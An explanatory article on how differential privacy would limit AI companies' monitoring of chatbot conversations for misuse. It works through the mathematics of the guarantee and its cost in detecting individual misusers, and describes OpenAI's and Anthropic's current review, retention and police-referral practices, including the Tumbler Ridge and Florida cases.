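# Differential privacy as a limit on monitoring chatbot conversations for misuse, and what it costs in accuracy

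## What does differential privacy promise, and which parts of monitoring could it limit?

Differential privacy is a mathematical guarantee that limits how much any one person's data can change the probability of any particular result released from an analysis. The computer scientists Cynthia Dwork, Frank McSherry, Kobbi Nissim and Adam Smith introduced it in 2006 for statistical databases such as censuses and medical surveys. Google, Apple and the US Census Bureau have since used it. Companies that run AI chatbots hold a newer kind of sensitive data, their users' conversations, which they scan for misuse and signs of distress. How much differential privacy could limit that scanning depends on what the company wants to find out.

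A company that monitors chatbot conversations sometimes wants a statistic about its users as a whole. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimated that around 0.15% of the people who use ChatGPT in a given week have conversations with explicit indicators of potential suicidal planning or intent. That estimate would be just as informative with any one user left out. At other times, the company needs to act on a particular conversation or user. Axios' *OpenAI to safeguard ChatGPT for teens and people in crisis* (2025) reported that OpenAI had also begun to send conversations with signs of acute distress to a different model, which works only if the software reacts to each individual conversation. Finding the account behind a fraud scheme likewise depends on data about that particular account.

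Measuring a population and identifying a person can both start from the same transcripts, and even the same classifier (the program that labels a conversation as worrying). Differential privacy allows population measurements, with some loss of accuracy, but prevents identifying a person because its definition rules out results that depend heavily on one person's data.

### The definition

Take two datasets, D and D′, that are identical except that one of them contains the data of one additional protected unit. The unit may be a message, a conversation or everything from one account, and whoever gives the guarantee has to say which; in what follows it is an account. Researchers call two such datasets neighbours. Now let M be an analysis with some randomness in it, so that running it twice on the same data can give two different answers. M satisfies (ε, δ)-differential privacy if, for every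 pair of neighbours and every set S of possible outputs,

Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

The inequality means that the probability of any output with a person's data is at most e^ε times its probability without that data, plus δ. It must also hold with the two datasets swapped, since either can be D. *URANIA* (Liu, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) uses this form of the definition for a Google research system that summarises chatbot conversations.

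The privacy budget, ε (epsilon), limits how much one person's data can change the probability of any output. At ε = 0, each output's probability would be the same whoever was in the data, so the release would carry no information about anyone. The probability can change by a factor of up to about 1.1 at ε = 0.1, 2.7 at ε = 1 and 148 at ε = 5. In *A Firm Foundation for Private Data Analysis*, Dwork had in mind values such as 0.01, 0.1 or, in some cases, ln 3 (about 1.1), and called the choice of ε a social question.

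Without the small allowance δ (delta), the bound is purely multiplicative, so an output that is impossible on one dataset must also be impossible on its neighbours. That rules out publishing even one record drawn at random from millions, because the record could not have appeared if its owner had been absent. A positive δ relaxes this rule, but too large a δ allows serious privacy violations. For example, a procedure that picks one of a million users at random and publishes everything that person ever typed satisfies the definition with ε = 0 and δ equal to one in a million, although it violates somebody's privacy on every run. A sensible δ is therefore far smaller than one divided by the number of users.

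The inequality's bound, a factor of e^ε plus δ, holds no matter what the reader of the output already knows or can learn from newspapers, voter rolls or gossip. This is the main advantage of differential privacy over stripping out names. When AOL released a log of searches, it had redacted the obvious identifiers and replaced each user ID with a random string, but a *New York Times* reporter still traced one search history to a particular resident of Georgia. Chatbot conversations are probably at least as idiosyncratic as searches.

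### One count, with and without one person

Suppose a company's classifier flags 40 users in a week for seeking help with fraud, and one of them is a woman named Anna. Without her data, the count would be 39. An observer who knows everyone else's data knows that the classifier flagged 39 other people, and can infer from the exact total that it flagged Anna too, even though a total of 40 looks like a harmless aggregate.

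The first step is to calculate the sensitivity, which is the most that one protected unit can change the number. For a count of users it is 1. For a count of messages it would be as large as the number of messages from the busiest account, so engineers cap how much of each account's data enters the analysis, which they call contribution bounding. For several counts released together, the sensitivity is the total change one unit can make across them. OpenAI gave separate weekly shares of users showing signs of possible psychosis or mania, suicidal planning, and emotional reliance on the chatbot, and noted that some users show signs of more than one. Removing one user could lower all three underlying counts by 1, so their joint sensitivity is 3. If each user could be in only one category, it would be 1 regardless of the number of categories.

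The Laplace mechanism then adds a random number z to the true answer. It draws z from the Laplace distribution, whose density, 1/(2b) · exp(−|z|/b), peaks sharply at zero and falls off exponentially on both sides. The scale b is the sensitivity divided by ε. For a count of users at ε = 1, b is 1.

This meets the definition because adding or removing Anna changes the density at any released value r by a factor of at most e ≈ 2.72. The density is ½ · exp(−|r − 40|) with her in the data and ½ · exp(−|r − 39|) without her, so the ratio of the first to the second is exp(|r − 39| − |r − 40|). Since 39 and 40 are 1 apart, the exponent lies between −1 and 1. A release of exactly 39.5 is equally likely with or without Anna, while any release of 40 or more is e times as likely with her, and any release of 39 or less is e times as likely without her.

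Suppose the company releases 41.3, and the observer began with a 1% suspicion that Anna was among the flagged users, or odds of 1 to 99. Bayes' rule multiplies the odds by 2.72, giving 2.72 to 99, or a probability of 2.67%. No other release could have raised the suspicion further, and a release of 38 would have lowered it to 0.37%. An attacker who knows everyone's data except the target's is in about as strong a position as an attacker can have. *Differential privacy in (a bit) more detail*, a blog post by the privacy researcher Ted, works through the same scenario and notes that the bounds also hold for attackers who know less.

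The price at ε = 1 is small. The noise has a standard deviation of about 1.4, and 95 times in 100 the released figure is within 3 of the truth. Other budgets strike other bargains:

| ε | Released count is within this distance of the truth, 95% of the time | A 1% suspicion can rise to | A 50% suspicion can rise to |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 30 | 1.1% | 52% |
| 0.5 | 6 | 1.6% | 62% |
| 1 | 3 | 2.7% | 73% |
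| 3 | 1 | 17% | 95% |
| 5 | 0.6 | 60% | 99% |

The guarantees in the bottom rows are weak. The last column also shows that a bound on the change in odds is less reassuring for people who are already under some suspicion than for people nobody suspects.

### More than one release

A company that monitors misuse will want a count every week, broken down by country, language and age group. If it answered the same question about the same data 100 times, adding fresh noise at ε = 1 each time, anyone could average the answers. The average would have a standard deviation of 0.14, which is small enough to tell 39 from 40 easily.

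Privacy losses add up over repeated analyses, a rule called composition. Two releases at ε each count as one release at 2ε, because the noise in each is independent, so the probabilities multiply, and so do the two factors of e^ε. For Anna, a second count at ε = 1 raises the ceiling on that 1% suspicion from 2.7% to 6.9%, and five counts in total raise it to 60%. A company that wants to keep the total ε at 1 over ten equally protected questions has to answer each at ε = 0.1, with ten times the noise. Dwork shows that the rule still holds when an analyst picks each question after seeing the answers to the earlier ones.

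Simpler defences, such as refusing questions about small groups, fail. *The Algorithmic Foundations of Differential Privacy* (Dwork and Roth, 2013) shows why with a medical example that also applies to chatbot monitoring. "How many users did the classifier flag?" and "How many users other than Anna did it flag?" are both questions about a huge group, but subtracting one exact answer from the other reveals whether Anna was flagged. Checking past questions for such pairs does not solve the problem, because a refusal can itself reveal the secret, and in a rich enough query language no algorithm can decide whether two questions form an attack. Storing the first answer and repeating it fails for a similar reason, since the same question can be asked in different words.

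An older theorem, which Dwork proves in a few lines, leaves little hope of avoiding the privacy budget by replacing differential privacy with another method. In the theorem, each user has one secret bit, flagged or not, and an observer can ask how many flagged users there are in any subset. If every answer is within E of the true count, the observer can reconstruct the whole list with at most 4E mistakes. The observer does this by brute force, checking every possible list and ruling out any that disagrees with some answer by more than E. The true list is never ruled out, and any other list that remains differs from it on at most 2E of the users who are really flagged and at most 2E of those who are not.

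With 40 flagged users and answers never off by more than 2, the rebuilt list has at most eight mistakes. Asking about every subset of a real user base is impractical, but noise well below the square root of the number of users, n, also fails to protect the list against roughly n · (log n)² randomly chosen questions. An analytics dashboard with enough filters answers a great many questions. Whatever the method, too many answers that are too accurate destroy privacy, a principle Dwork and Roth call the Fundamental Law of Information Recovery.

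Anything computed from a differentially private release, without going back to the data, keeps the same guarantee. Gaboardi's lecture slides, *Differential Privacy*, list this resilience to post-processing among the basic properties. The company can therefore round a released figure of 41.3 to 41, plot it or give it to a language model without using any more of the privacy budget.

URANIA uses both rules. The system groups conversations with a private clustering algorithm, then adds noise to the cluster sizes and to a tally of keywords in each cluster. Its total ε is the sum of the budgets for these three steps. A language model then writes a readable summary of each cluster from the noisy keywords alone, which adds nothing to ε. If the model also read even one transcript, the privacy proof would no longer apply.

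### Who adds the noise

This section has so far described the central model, in which the company holds the true data and adds noise to what it releases. That model depends on trusting whoever holds the data. In the local model, each person's device adds noise before it sends anything, so nobody else has the true values. *Threat Models for Differential Privacy*, a post from the US standards agency NIST, places a privacy barrier between the data holder and the analyst in the central model, and between each person and the data holder in the local model.

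The oldest local method is randomised response, which survey researchers devised for embarrassing questions. Each respondent flips a coin in private and answers truthfully if it lands heads. If it lands tails, they flip again and answer yes for heads or no for tails. Someone whose true answer is yes therefore says yes 75% of the time, compared with 25% for someone whose true answer is no. The ratio of these probabilities is 3, so the method satisfies differential privacy with ε = ln 3, or about 1.1. Researchers can still estimate how many people's true answer is yes. In Ted's example, 400 of 1,000 people say yes. About 500 people answer by the second coin flip, and about 250 of them say yes. That leaves about 150 yeses among the 500 truthful answers, or 30%.

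The local model is less accurate than the central model because every participant adds noise. Dwork puts the error of randomised response on the order of the square root of the number of people, while the central model's error does not grow with the population. Among a million users, those coins would give a count with a standard deviation of about 870, compared with 1.3 for the Laplace mechanism at the same ε. Noise would hide a group of 40 flagged users in the first count but not in the second. The NIST post gives the example of Apple, which uses the local model to learn which emojis are popular and gets useful results only for the most popular ones. Intermediate designs fall between the two models in accuracy. In one, a partly trusted "shuffler" mixes batches of lightly noised reports before the analyst sees them.

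The local model has another weakness for chatbots. A chatbot that runs on a company's servers has to receive the text in order to answer it, so adding noise to a report from the user's phone about the conversation hides nothing from the company. Local noise makes sense for chatbots that run on the user's device. For the rest, the central model is the realistic one, but it can limit monitoring only if the staff who read the noisy statistics cannot also open the transcripts.

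### Limiting results is not limiting access

The inequality constrains M's output, not what the company collects, how long it keeps it or which employees can open it. A company could publish a differentially private weekly count of suicidal users and still let every contractor read the conversations behind it. According to the NIST post, differential privacy gives no protection if a server is hacked. *Guidelines for Evaluating Differential Privacy Guarantees* (Near and Darais, 2023), a draft that NIST replaced with a final version in March 2025, warns that a leak of the raw data nullifies any guarantee established for it.

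Securing the transcripts is also not enough on its own. Dwork started from the premise that privacy remains a problem even when encryption and access control are sound and the data holder's motives are good, because correct answers to permitted questions can still expose a person. Exact counts would have exposed Anna even if access to the transcripts had been restricted.

The privacy guarantee that Liu and colleagues give for URANIA covers only the set of summaries the system releases. To test the system, they also keep a map from each conversation to the summary it was assigned to. They state that this map violates differential privacy and that the system never returns it. An investigator who saw a summary describing an attack in preparation would ask for this map first.

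A system can protect both the raw records and the results analysts see, with a separate mechanism for each. *Toward provably private analytics and insights into GenAI use* (Cheu, Lagzdin and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that Google runs in production to learn how people use AI tools. The user's device encrypts a record and attaches a policy listing the programs that may process it. A key service releases decryption keys only to those programs. Both the key service and the programs run in trusted execution environments, hardware-isolated areas whose operator cannot read the data inside. There, a language model turns each upload separately into structured data, and analysts see only the results of a differentially private aggregation step. Public logs let outsiders check that the approved code, with the approved ε and δ, handles the data.

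This design uses hardware to limit access to the data and noise to limit what the results reveal. Neither fully controls how long data is retained. The keys expire after a set time, but Cheu and colleagues describe the time limit as best-effort and say that outsiders cannot verify it. They also concede that the system does not yet prevent leaks through side channels such as the timing of computations or the length of encrypted files.

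Dwork describes pan-private algorithms, which extend differential privacy to storage. Their internal memory is differentially private as well as their output, so anyone who obtains the memory, by subpoena or intrusion, learns little about any one person. Suppose a company wants to know what share of its accounts a classifier has flagged, without keeping a list of the flagged ones. It creates a table with one bit per account and sets each bit by a fair coin flip. Whenever the classifier flags an account, the program replaces that account's bit with the flip of a slightly loaded coin, which lands on 1 with probability ½ + ε/4, and discards the conversation. To estimate the share of flagged accounts, the company subtracts ½ from the fraction of 1s and multiplies the result by 4/ε. It then adds a little Laplace noise to protect the published figure. A single bit reveals little, because an account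 that was never flagged also has a 1 half the time.

The estimates are inaccurate for rare events. With a million accounts and ε = 1, the standard deviation is about 0.2 percentage points, which is larger than the 0.15% that OpenAI reported for suicidal planning. By design, the table is also useless for finding individual users. It protects them only if the company keeps no ordinary log of the same conversations.

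### General facts that apply to a person anyway

In 1977 the statistician Tore Dalenius proposed that a statistical database should reveal nothing about a person that could not be learned without it. This goal is stricter than differential privacy, and no useful database can meet it. Dwork gives the example of an observer who already knows that Alan Turing is two inches taller than the average Lithuanian woman. The observer can work out Turing's height from a database of average heights, even if Turing is not in it.

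Differential privacy gives up that goal and instead compares two worlds, one with the person's data and one without. In an example from Dwork (2011), a study finds that smoking causes cancer, and the finding raises the insurance premiums of Mary, who smokes. Her premiums would have risen whether or not her own records were in the study, so differential privacy does not count this as a breach. *Bayesian and Frequentist Semantics for Common Variations of Differential Privacy* (2022), written about the 2020 US census, makes the point in technical terms. If privacy were judged by comparing an observer's beliefs before and after a release, learning any general fact, including the link between smoking and cancer, would count as a violation.

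This is reasonable for medical research, where the alternative is to learn nothing, but it leaves much of monitoring unrestricted. A company could run a differentially private study of its conversations and learn that people who write in a certain way late at night are much more likely to be planning self-harm, or that a certain sequence of chemistry questions tends to come before a request for something dangerous. The study would respect the guarantee for every user in it. The company could then build a classifier on the finding and run it on any user's conversations, whether or not that user was in the study. Each run would be a new analysis of one person's data that gives an exact answer, and the noise in the earlier study would not limit it.

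## How do AI companies monitor conversations now?

OpenAI, which makes the chatbot ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude, both run classifiers on individual conversations. Either company may report a user to the police if a conversation looks dangerous enough. OpenAI described its process in April 2026, two months after a mass shooting in Canada by someone whose account it had already banned.

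### From flag to referral

Monitoring starts with automated scanning. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) lists the tools that scan what users write and how they behave, including classifiers, reasoning models, blocklists and hash-matching, which compares a file's digital fingerprint with those of known illegal images.

When one of these tools flags a conversation or an account, a trained reviewer reads the surrounding conversation and looks at the user's behaviour over time. This context matters because software can detect a worrying phrase but miss what the user meant. For example, a novelist and a would-be attacker may ask the same question about a rifle. One flagged message can therefore let a stranger see much of a user's history. The reviewer can dismiss the flag, decide that the user broke the rules, or escalate the case.

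OpenAI closes a user's account for a serious enough breach. It may also ban the person's other accounts and try to block new ones. The user can appeal. Most enforcement ends there, without involving anyone outside the company. Staff investigate a small number of cases further, assessing the risk against structured criteria and consulting mental health and behavioural experts about difficult cases. OpenAI notifies the police when conversations indicate "an imminent and credible risk of harm to others", even if the user hasn't specified a target, a means and a time.

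If a parent has linked their account to a teenager's, OpenAI may alert the parent when its software and reviewers detect signs that the teenager may be in acute distress. The parent gets only the information needed to keep the teenager safe and cannot read the conversations.

OpenAI announced quicker interventions in autumn 2026. According to Constantin's *ChatGPT teen safety* (2026), ChatGPT will be able to end a chat automatically when a user seems fixated on violence, and OpenAI may pause the account if this happens several times. When someone tries to find child sexual abuse material, ChatGPT shows them a warning, and OpenAI removes the conversation and pauses their access for 24 hours, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Releases Free CSAM Detection Tool and ChatGPT Warnings* (2026). Repeated violations can lead to longer restrictions, a closed account or a report to the authorities.

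Anthropic has a similar range of penalties. It can warn users, suspend them or end their access.

### How long the records last

Anthropic keeps an ordinary Claude conversation for five years if the user's settings allow training on it and for 30 days otherwise, according to the news site AiNews. If a classifier flags a chat as breaking the usage policy, Anthropic instead keeps the text for up to two years and the classifier's scores for up to seven.

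A score can therefore be kept for five years after the conversation behind it is deleted, and during that time nobody can reread the text to check whether the classifier was right. Such a record is nearly the opposite of the pan-private table described earlier, whose stored bits reveal little about anyone.

Anthropic may keep any chat beyond these periods if the law requires it, or to resolve a dispute or combat violations of its policy. It may also keep de-identified data longer for research or statistics.

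### The Tumbler Ridge shooting

In June 2025, OpenAI's automated system flagged a ChatGPT account belonging to Jesse Van Rootselaar, a Canadian teenager. Human reviewers then had to decide whether she had broken the rules and whether to tell the police. OpenAI banned the account but did not tell the police.

Eight months later, eight people were killed in Tumbler Ridge, a remote town in western Canada. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting* (2026) reported that Canadian police alleged Van Rootselaar, 18, had killed them and injured about 25 others before taking her own life.

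In a letter to Canada's AI minister on 26 February, OpenAI's vice president of global policy explained that reviewers had not identified the "credible and imminent planning" that the company required for a referral (O'Leary, 2026). She also disclosed that the suspect had a second account. OpenAI has a system for detecting banned users who return, but it found this account only after the suspect's name became public. It then gave the account to the police.

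By the time of the letter, OpenAI had loosened its criteria for referrals. O'Leary said that under the new criteria, the company would report the June 2025 account if it were discovered today. She also promised a direct point of contact for Canadian police, further work on the criteria with the Canadian government, and referrals to local helplines for users in distress. She said OpenAI would get better at catching people who return after a ban and would periodically reassess the thresholds at which its automated systems flag possible violence.

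The software had found the first account, but reviewers then judged the risk too low for a referral, and OpenAI failed to connect the second account with the first. Better statistics about ChatGPT's users would not have helped with either problem, and the main remedies involve examining particular people more closely.

The case shows that a high threshold for referrals can allow serious harm. How much harm a lower threshold would do depends on how many of the other people OpenAI banned for similar conversations never hurt anyone, and O'Leary did not give that number.

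### The arrest in Florida

On 26 September 2026, a woman in Florida allegedly told Claude that she would "shoot up" the Lee County Sheriff's Office. The next day she wrote that she had a new gun. *'You are never truly anonymous'* (Constantin, 2026) describes the case using the arrest report. According to investigators, Anthropic's platform monitors for key phrases and threatening content, and her statements were severe enough to go to a human review team, which reported them to law enforcement. Deputies detained her at home without incident, and court records list a felony charge filed on 30 September.

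She later said that she uses AI like a "diary", according to the sheriff. That remark may matter in court because Florida's law against sending written threats to carry out a mass shooting, a felony, applies only if the threat is made in a way that lets another person view it, as TechSpot's *Florida woman used Claude as a diary* (2026) explains. A private paper diary would presumably not count, but a message to a chatbot might, because the company's staff can read it.

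Anthropic's privacy policy allows it to share personal data with the police if it believes in good faith that this is "reasonably necessary" to prevent serious harm to a person or property. That wording is broader than OpenAI's, which requires the risk to be imminent and does not mention property. The two are not quite comparable, though, because Anthropic's policy describes what the company may do, while OpenAI's describes when it acts.

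How often Anthropic makes such reports is unclear. Its account of government requests for the second half of 2025 lists no emergency requests from law enforcement, but it excludes referrals Anthropic makes on its own initiative, according to a Tom's Hardware article quoted in Slashdot's *Anthropic Reports Florida Woman's Claude 'Diary' Threat to Law Enforcement* (2026).

### How many referrals, and how many mistakes

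On 30 October 2026, OpenAI disclosed that it had made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement between July and September. *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* (Rijo, 2026) points out that the company did not say how many users or conversations these came from, and gave no figure for any earlier quarter. OpenAI also did not break the total down by country, kind of threat or outcome. It did not give the number of bans, pauses and automatically ended chats either, according to the news site Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says It Made Over 200 Law Enforcement Referrals in Q3 2026* (2026).

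OpenAI has promised to publish a Community Safety Report every six months. The first is due in early 2027 and will cover the second half of 2026. OpenAI says the report will include "relevant data", but Rijo notes that the company has not listed the measures it will publish.

Reports of child sexual abuse material are far more common than referrals over violence. OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* page lists 126,597 reports to the US National Center for Missing and Exploited Children in the first half of 2026. After adjusting for the longer period, that is about 300 for every police referral. The same page lists 146 government requests for the content of users' data and 28 emergency requests over those six months. The periods differ, but OpenAI now seems to refer users' conversations to the police more often than governments request them.

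Figures on errors are scarcer and easy to misread. Anthropic banned 11.4 million accounts in the first half of 2026. It received 398,000 appeals and overturned 42,000 bans, or about 11% of the number of appeals. In the previous half-year, it received 52,000 appeals and overturned 1,700 bans, or about 3%. The rise might mean that its detectors made more mistakes, or that its staff became more willing to admit them.

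Neither percentage is a false positive rate, which is the share of innocent users a detector flags. Appeals leave out banned users who didn't appeal and users whose flags a reviewer dismissed before any ban. Anthropic also bans accounts for breaking its commercial terms and for using Claude from unsupported countries, so the 11.4 million covers more than dangerous conversations.

OpenAI has published more informative evidence of how often a detector is wrong, though for images, not text. In November 2026, it released a new classifier for child sexual abuse material. Based on a test on images users had uploaded, OpenAI estimated that the new classifier would flag 48% fewer images than its existing tool while finding roughly as many abusive ones. If so, at least about 48 of every 100 images the old tool flagged were false alarms.

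The new tool makes mistakes too. Newsroom America reports results from early partners that tested it. At fal, reviewers confirmed 72% of the high-confidence flags as previously unknown abuse material. At invideo AI, one flagged case in four led to a ban. The two figures measure different things, but both suggest that human review matters even when the target is much better defined than "might become violent".

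### Should companies report sooner?

Two governments have argued in court that OpenAI did too little. British Columbia, where Tumbler Ridge is located, is suing the company and its chief executive, Sam Altman, claiming that the company could have prevented the shooting there. Florida sued both in June 2026, alleging that ChatGPT had contributed to harms including a 2025 shooting at Florida State University. The argument for earlier reporting is that a police visit harms an innocent person far less than a missed attack harms its victims, and that the company may be the only one that has seen the warning.

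OpenAI says its referrals are disrupting violent plots. One of the two news stories it linked as support is about a Brazilian farmer who allegedly talked over two months of chats about murdering his eight-year-old son and attacking the police. OpenAI reported this to the FBI, which passed the information to Brazil's justice ministry. If the accusation is true, the referral may have saved the boy's life.

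The case also shows how seriously a referral can affect the person it names. According to Rijo, the man spent 54 days in custody before being released with an electronic bracelet and an order to stay away from his son. His lawyer denies that he is guilty and argues that OpenAI gave investigators only what he typed, without ChatGPT's replies. A user's messages can be hard to interpret on their own, especially if the replies would show that the user was writing fiction or answering a question.

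The other argument against reporting sooner is that people tell chatbots things they would not say in public. Tran, Lu and colleagues surveyed 300 ChatGPT users in the United States (*Understanding Privacy Norms Around LLM-Based Chatbots*, 2025). Of these, 82% called chatbot conversations sensitive or highly sensitive, which ranked the conversations above emails and below phone calls. Nearly half had asked ChatGPT for advice on health or wellness, and about a quarter had used it for mental health support.

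They confided in it as if their chats were private, but they were not confident of that. Asked to rate from 0 to 100 how much they agreed that their chats would stay private, they gave an average answer of 40.

The survey centered on an experiment in which each participant read 30 short scenarios about somebody sharing ChatGPT conversations, and rated from 0 to 100 how appropriate this was and how much it would concern them. The researchers randomly varied seven details, including who received the conversations, for what purpose, and whether the user had consented. The average appropriateness rating was 38.

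Consent had the largest effect: scenarios in which users did not know about the data collection scored about 4 points lower than those in which they had been asked first. Leaving personal details in the text lowered scores by 2 points, and failing to anonymise the conversations lowered them by a little over 1. These effects are small on a 100-point scale. Neither the recipient nor the purpose made a detectable difference, even though the recipients included a hospital and a government agency, and the purposes included fighting terrorism.

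The results don't establish that users oppose police referrals, because the scenarios were about sharing conversations in general and none described a user who had threatened to kill someone. The sample also had a higher share of men, Democrats and college graduates than the US population. Still, the results suggest that a good cause isn't enough to make people comfortable with others reading their chats. A police referral also can't keep two of the safeguards that helped, anonymity and the removal of personal details.

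People outside safety teams may also read users' conversations. TechSpot reports that contractors who check the output of Microsoft Copilot's image editor can see users' prompts and uploaded photos, and that their job is to judge whether the results are accurate, not to look for misuse.

### Which steps single out a person

The same flagged conversation can end up as one unit in a published total or as a report with a name on it. Sorting the outputs of monitoring by whom they describe gives a lopsided list:

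| Output | Whom it describes |
|---|---|
| Classifier's flag and stored score | One conversation or account |
| Reviewer's assessment | One user |
| Warning, pause or ban | One user |
| Alert to a parent | One user |
| Report to the police or a child-protection body | One user |
| Totals of bans, appeals and referrals | All users together |
| Estimates of prevalence, such as OpenAI's weekly share of users with signs of suicidal planning | All users together |
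| Summaries of many conversations, such as those from Anthropic's Clio, now called Anthropic Insights | Groups of users |

Differential privacy could protect the totals with almost no loss of accuracy. At ε = 1, the noise would rarely change the number of people referred in a quarter by more than 3. OpenAI's published figure, "over 200", is already less precise than that.

Noise cannot do the same for a report about one user, because a reviewer has to read what the user really wrote, and deputies in Florida needed the right woman's address. OpenAI relies on restricted reviewer access, secure systems and confidentiality rules at this stage, and it does not mention differential privacy in its description of the process.

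## Can a differentially private system identify one user who is misusing a chatbot?

A differentially private system cannot identify one user who is misusing a chatbot at a strong privacy setting. Noise that barely changes a weekly count of 40 flagged users is enough to hide the count for a single account, which can only be 0 or 1.

Suppose a company wants an alert when Anna's account contains a fraud scheme, and it has a perfect classifier that returns 1 for an account with misuse and 0 for a harmless one. To meet the guarantee at ε = 1, the system adds Laplace noise with a scale of 1 and alerts staff if the result exceeds a threshold. With a threshold of ½, midway between the two outputs, the noise would push 30% of harmless accounts over it. To flag only one harmless account in 1,000, the company has to raise the threshold to 6.2. An account with real misuse starts at 1, so the noise must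 add at least 5.2 to trigger an alert, which happens 0.27% of the time. The system would catch about three of every 1,000 fraudsters, compared with one if it flagged one account in 1,000 at random.

### The limit on detection

Laplace noise is not to blame for this. An alert about Anna is an output of the analysis, so the inequality that defines differential privacy applies to it. Let S be the set of outputs that flag her, D the data with her misuse in it, and D′ the same data without her account. Then Pr[M(D) ∈ S] is the detection rate, the chance that the system flags her if she is misusing the chatbot. Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] is the chance that it flags her when it has no data from her at all. A sensible system is at least as likely to flag a harmless account as a missing one, so this second chance is no higher than the false positive rate. Substituting both into the definition gives

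detection rate ≤ e^ε × false positive rate + δ

The δ term has little effect on the detection rate. For a service with a million users, a δ of one in ten million would add 0.00001 percentage points.

A strange design that flagged missing accounts more often than harmless ones could do slightly better. Replacing Anna's harmful account with a harmless one takes two steps, a removal and an addition, so the factor could rise from e^ε to at most e^(2ε). At ε = 1 and a false positive rate of 0.1%, that would raise the ceiling from 0.27% to 0.74%.

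The false positive rate in the formula is the chance of flagging Anna's own account if its contents were harmless. This equals the rate for harmless users in general unless the company has another reason to suspect her, such as a tip from the police. Differential privacy limits only what the company can learn from her chat data, so the company can still act on the tip.

These are the highest detection rates that the guarantee allows, ignoring δ:

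| ε | False positive rate of 1% | False positive rate of 0.1% | False positive rate of 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.1% | 0.11% | 0.011% |
| 1 | 2.7% | 0.27% | 0.027% |
| 3 | 20% | 2.0% | 0.20% |
| 5 | 99.3% | 15% | 1.5% |
| 7 | 99.9% | 99.9% | 11% |
| 9 | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | 81% |

Near 100%, a second limit is tighter. Applying the same inequality to the absence of an alert shows that the system misses at least a share e^−ε × (1 − false positive rate − δ) of the real cases.

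To catch 90% of misusers, ε has to be at least ln(0.9/f), where f is the false positive rate. That minimum is about 6.8 for one false alarm per 1,000 harmless users and 9.1 for one per 10,000. A large chatbot service might want one per million, which requires an ε of at least 13.7.

### An attacker's test and a company's test

The derivation treats an alert as a hypothesis test. The null hypothesis is that the account is harmless. A false alarm rejects this hypothesis when it is true, and a missed case fails to reject it when it is false. Dong, Roth and Su (2019), in *Gaussian Differential Privacy*, credit Wasserman and Zhou (2010) with first interpreting differential privacy this way. They state the same limit for an attacker who tries to work out from a release whether a particular person is in the data. At small ε and δ, the attacker's test is hardly better than guessing, which is the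 purpose of the guarantee. A company looking for a user who is misusing its chatbot runs the same test on the same kind of output, so the limit applies to it too, whatever its motives.

Kairouz, Oh and Viswanath (2013), in *The Composition Theorem for Differential Privacy*, proved that a mechanism is differentially private if and only if it obeys the two limits on false alarms and missed cases for every pair of neighbouring datasets and every rule for deciding when to raise the alarm. A system that beat the limit for even one account would therefore not satisfy the definition at the stated ε and δ.

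Other versions of the guarantee also limit detection. Dong and colleagues replace ε and δ with a curve that gives the lowest possible miss rate at each false positive rate. In their Gaussian version, detecting one person's data is at least as hard as telling whether a single number came from a bell curve centred on 0 or one centred on μ, both with a standard deviation of 1. With μ = 1 and a false positive rate of 0.1%, the chance of detecting a misuser is at most 1.8%. Catching 90% of misusers at that false positive rate requires a μ of about 4.4. For a count, this means noise with a standard deviation of less than a quarter of one user's contribution, which would hide almost nothing.

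### Better classifiers, more data and human review

Every detector makes mistakes, with or without a privacy guarantee, and better training or human review can reduce them. The privacy limit is a separate source of error. In the example of Anna, the classifier never makes mistakes, so any error comes from the privacy limit.

Differential privacy leaves little room for a better classifier to improve detection. Suppose a classifier catches 90% of misusers and flags 1% of harmless accounts. With Laplace noise at ε = 1 and a threshold that keeps false alarms at 0.1%, the system catches 0.25% of misusers. Replacing the classifier with a perfect one raises that to 0.27%. Without the noise, the same replacement would eliminate every mistake.

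Adding a cleverer program after the noise cannot help either, because post-processing leaves the guarantee, and therefore the ceiling, unchanged.

More data about other users can improve the classifier but can't raise the limit on detection, because the inequality holds whatever the rest of the dataset contains. A longer history from Anna doesn't raise it either, as long as the protected unit is her whole account, so a year of fraud is subject to the same limit as a single message. The company could run a new test every week at ε = 1, but the privacy losses add up under composition. After seven weeks the total ε is 7, and the limit no longer rules out catching 90% of persistent misusers at a false positive rate of 0.1%, but the guarantee is weaker for everyone tested. The same arithmetic applies if the guarantee covers single conversations at ε = 1 and a user has seven of them.

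The service could instead accept many false alarms and have people review the flagged users. With the threshold at ½, the noisy system flags 70% of misusers and 30% of harmless users. In a service with a million users, reviewers would have to read the chats of about 300,000 harmless people. Because the reviewers' verdicts would depend on what users actually wrote, the list of confirmed misusers would not be differentially private, and the noise would not protect anyone whose chats were reviewed.

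The same problem arises in detecting outliers, the records that look unlike the rest. In *How to Accurately and Privately Identify Anomalies*, Asif, Papakonstantinou and Vaidya (2019) consider any yes-or-no question whose correct answer changes when one record is added or removed. On at least one of the two datasets, with or without that record, a differentially private mechanism with δ = 0 must answer wrongly with a probability of at least 1/(1 + e^ε), which is 27% at ε = 1. Designers can reduce one type of error by accepting more of the other, but at ε = 1, lowering the false alarm rate to 0.1% raises the rate of missed cases to 99.73%. They conclude that private anomaly detection needs a different definition of privacy.

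*Differentially Private Analysis of Outliers* (2015) calls outlier detection and privacy protection "intrinsically conflicting tasks" and proposes counting the outliers in a region of the data instead of identifying them. Ted likewise lists finding individual outliers as a poor fit for differential privacy.

### Could the company just choose a large ε?

The ε values of 6.8 and 9.1 are within the range practitioners use. *Reconciling Privacy and Explainability in High-Stakes* (2024) adopts Google's three-tier scale, in which an ε of up to 1 gives strong guarantees, up to 10 is a practical compromise, and anything higher leaves people highly vulnerable. An alert system that caught 90% of misusers could fall in the middle tier. Forbidding an alert at ε = 7 may seem arbitrary if a company can publish statistics at the same setting.

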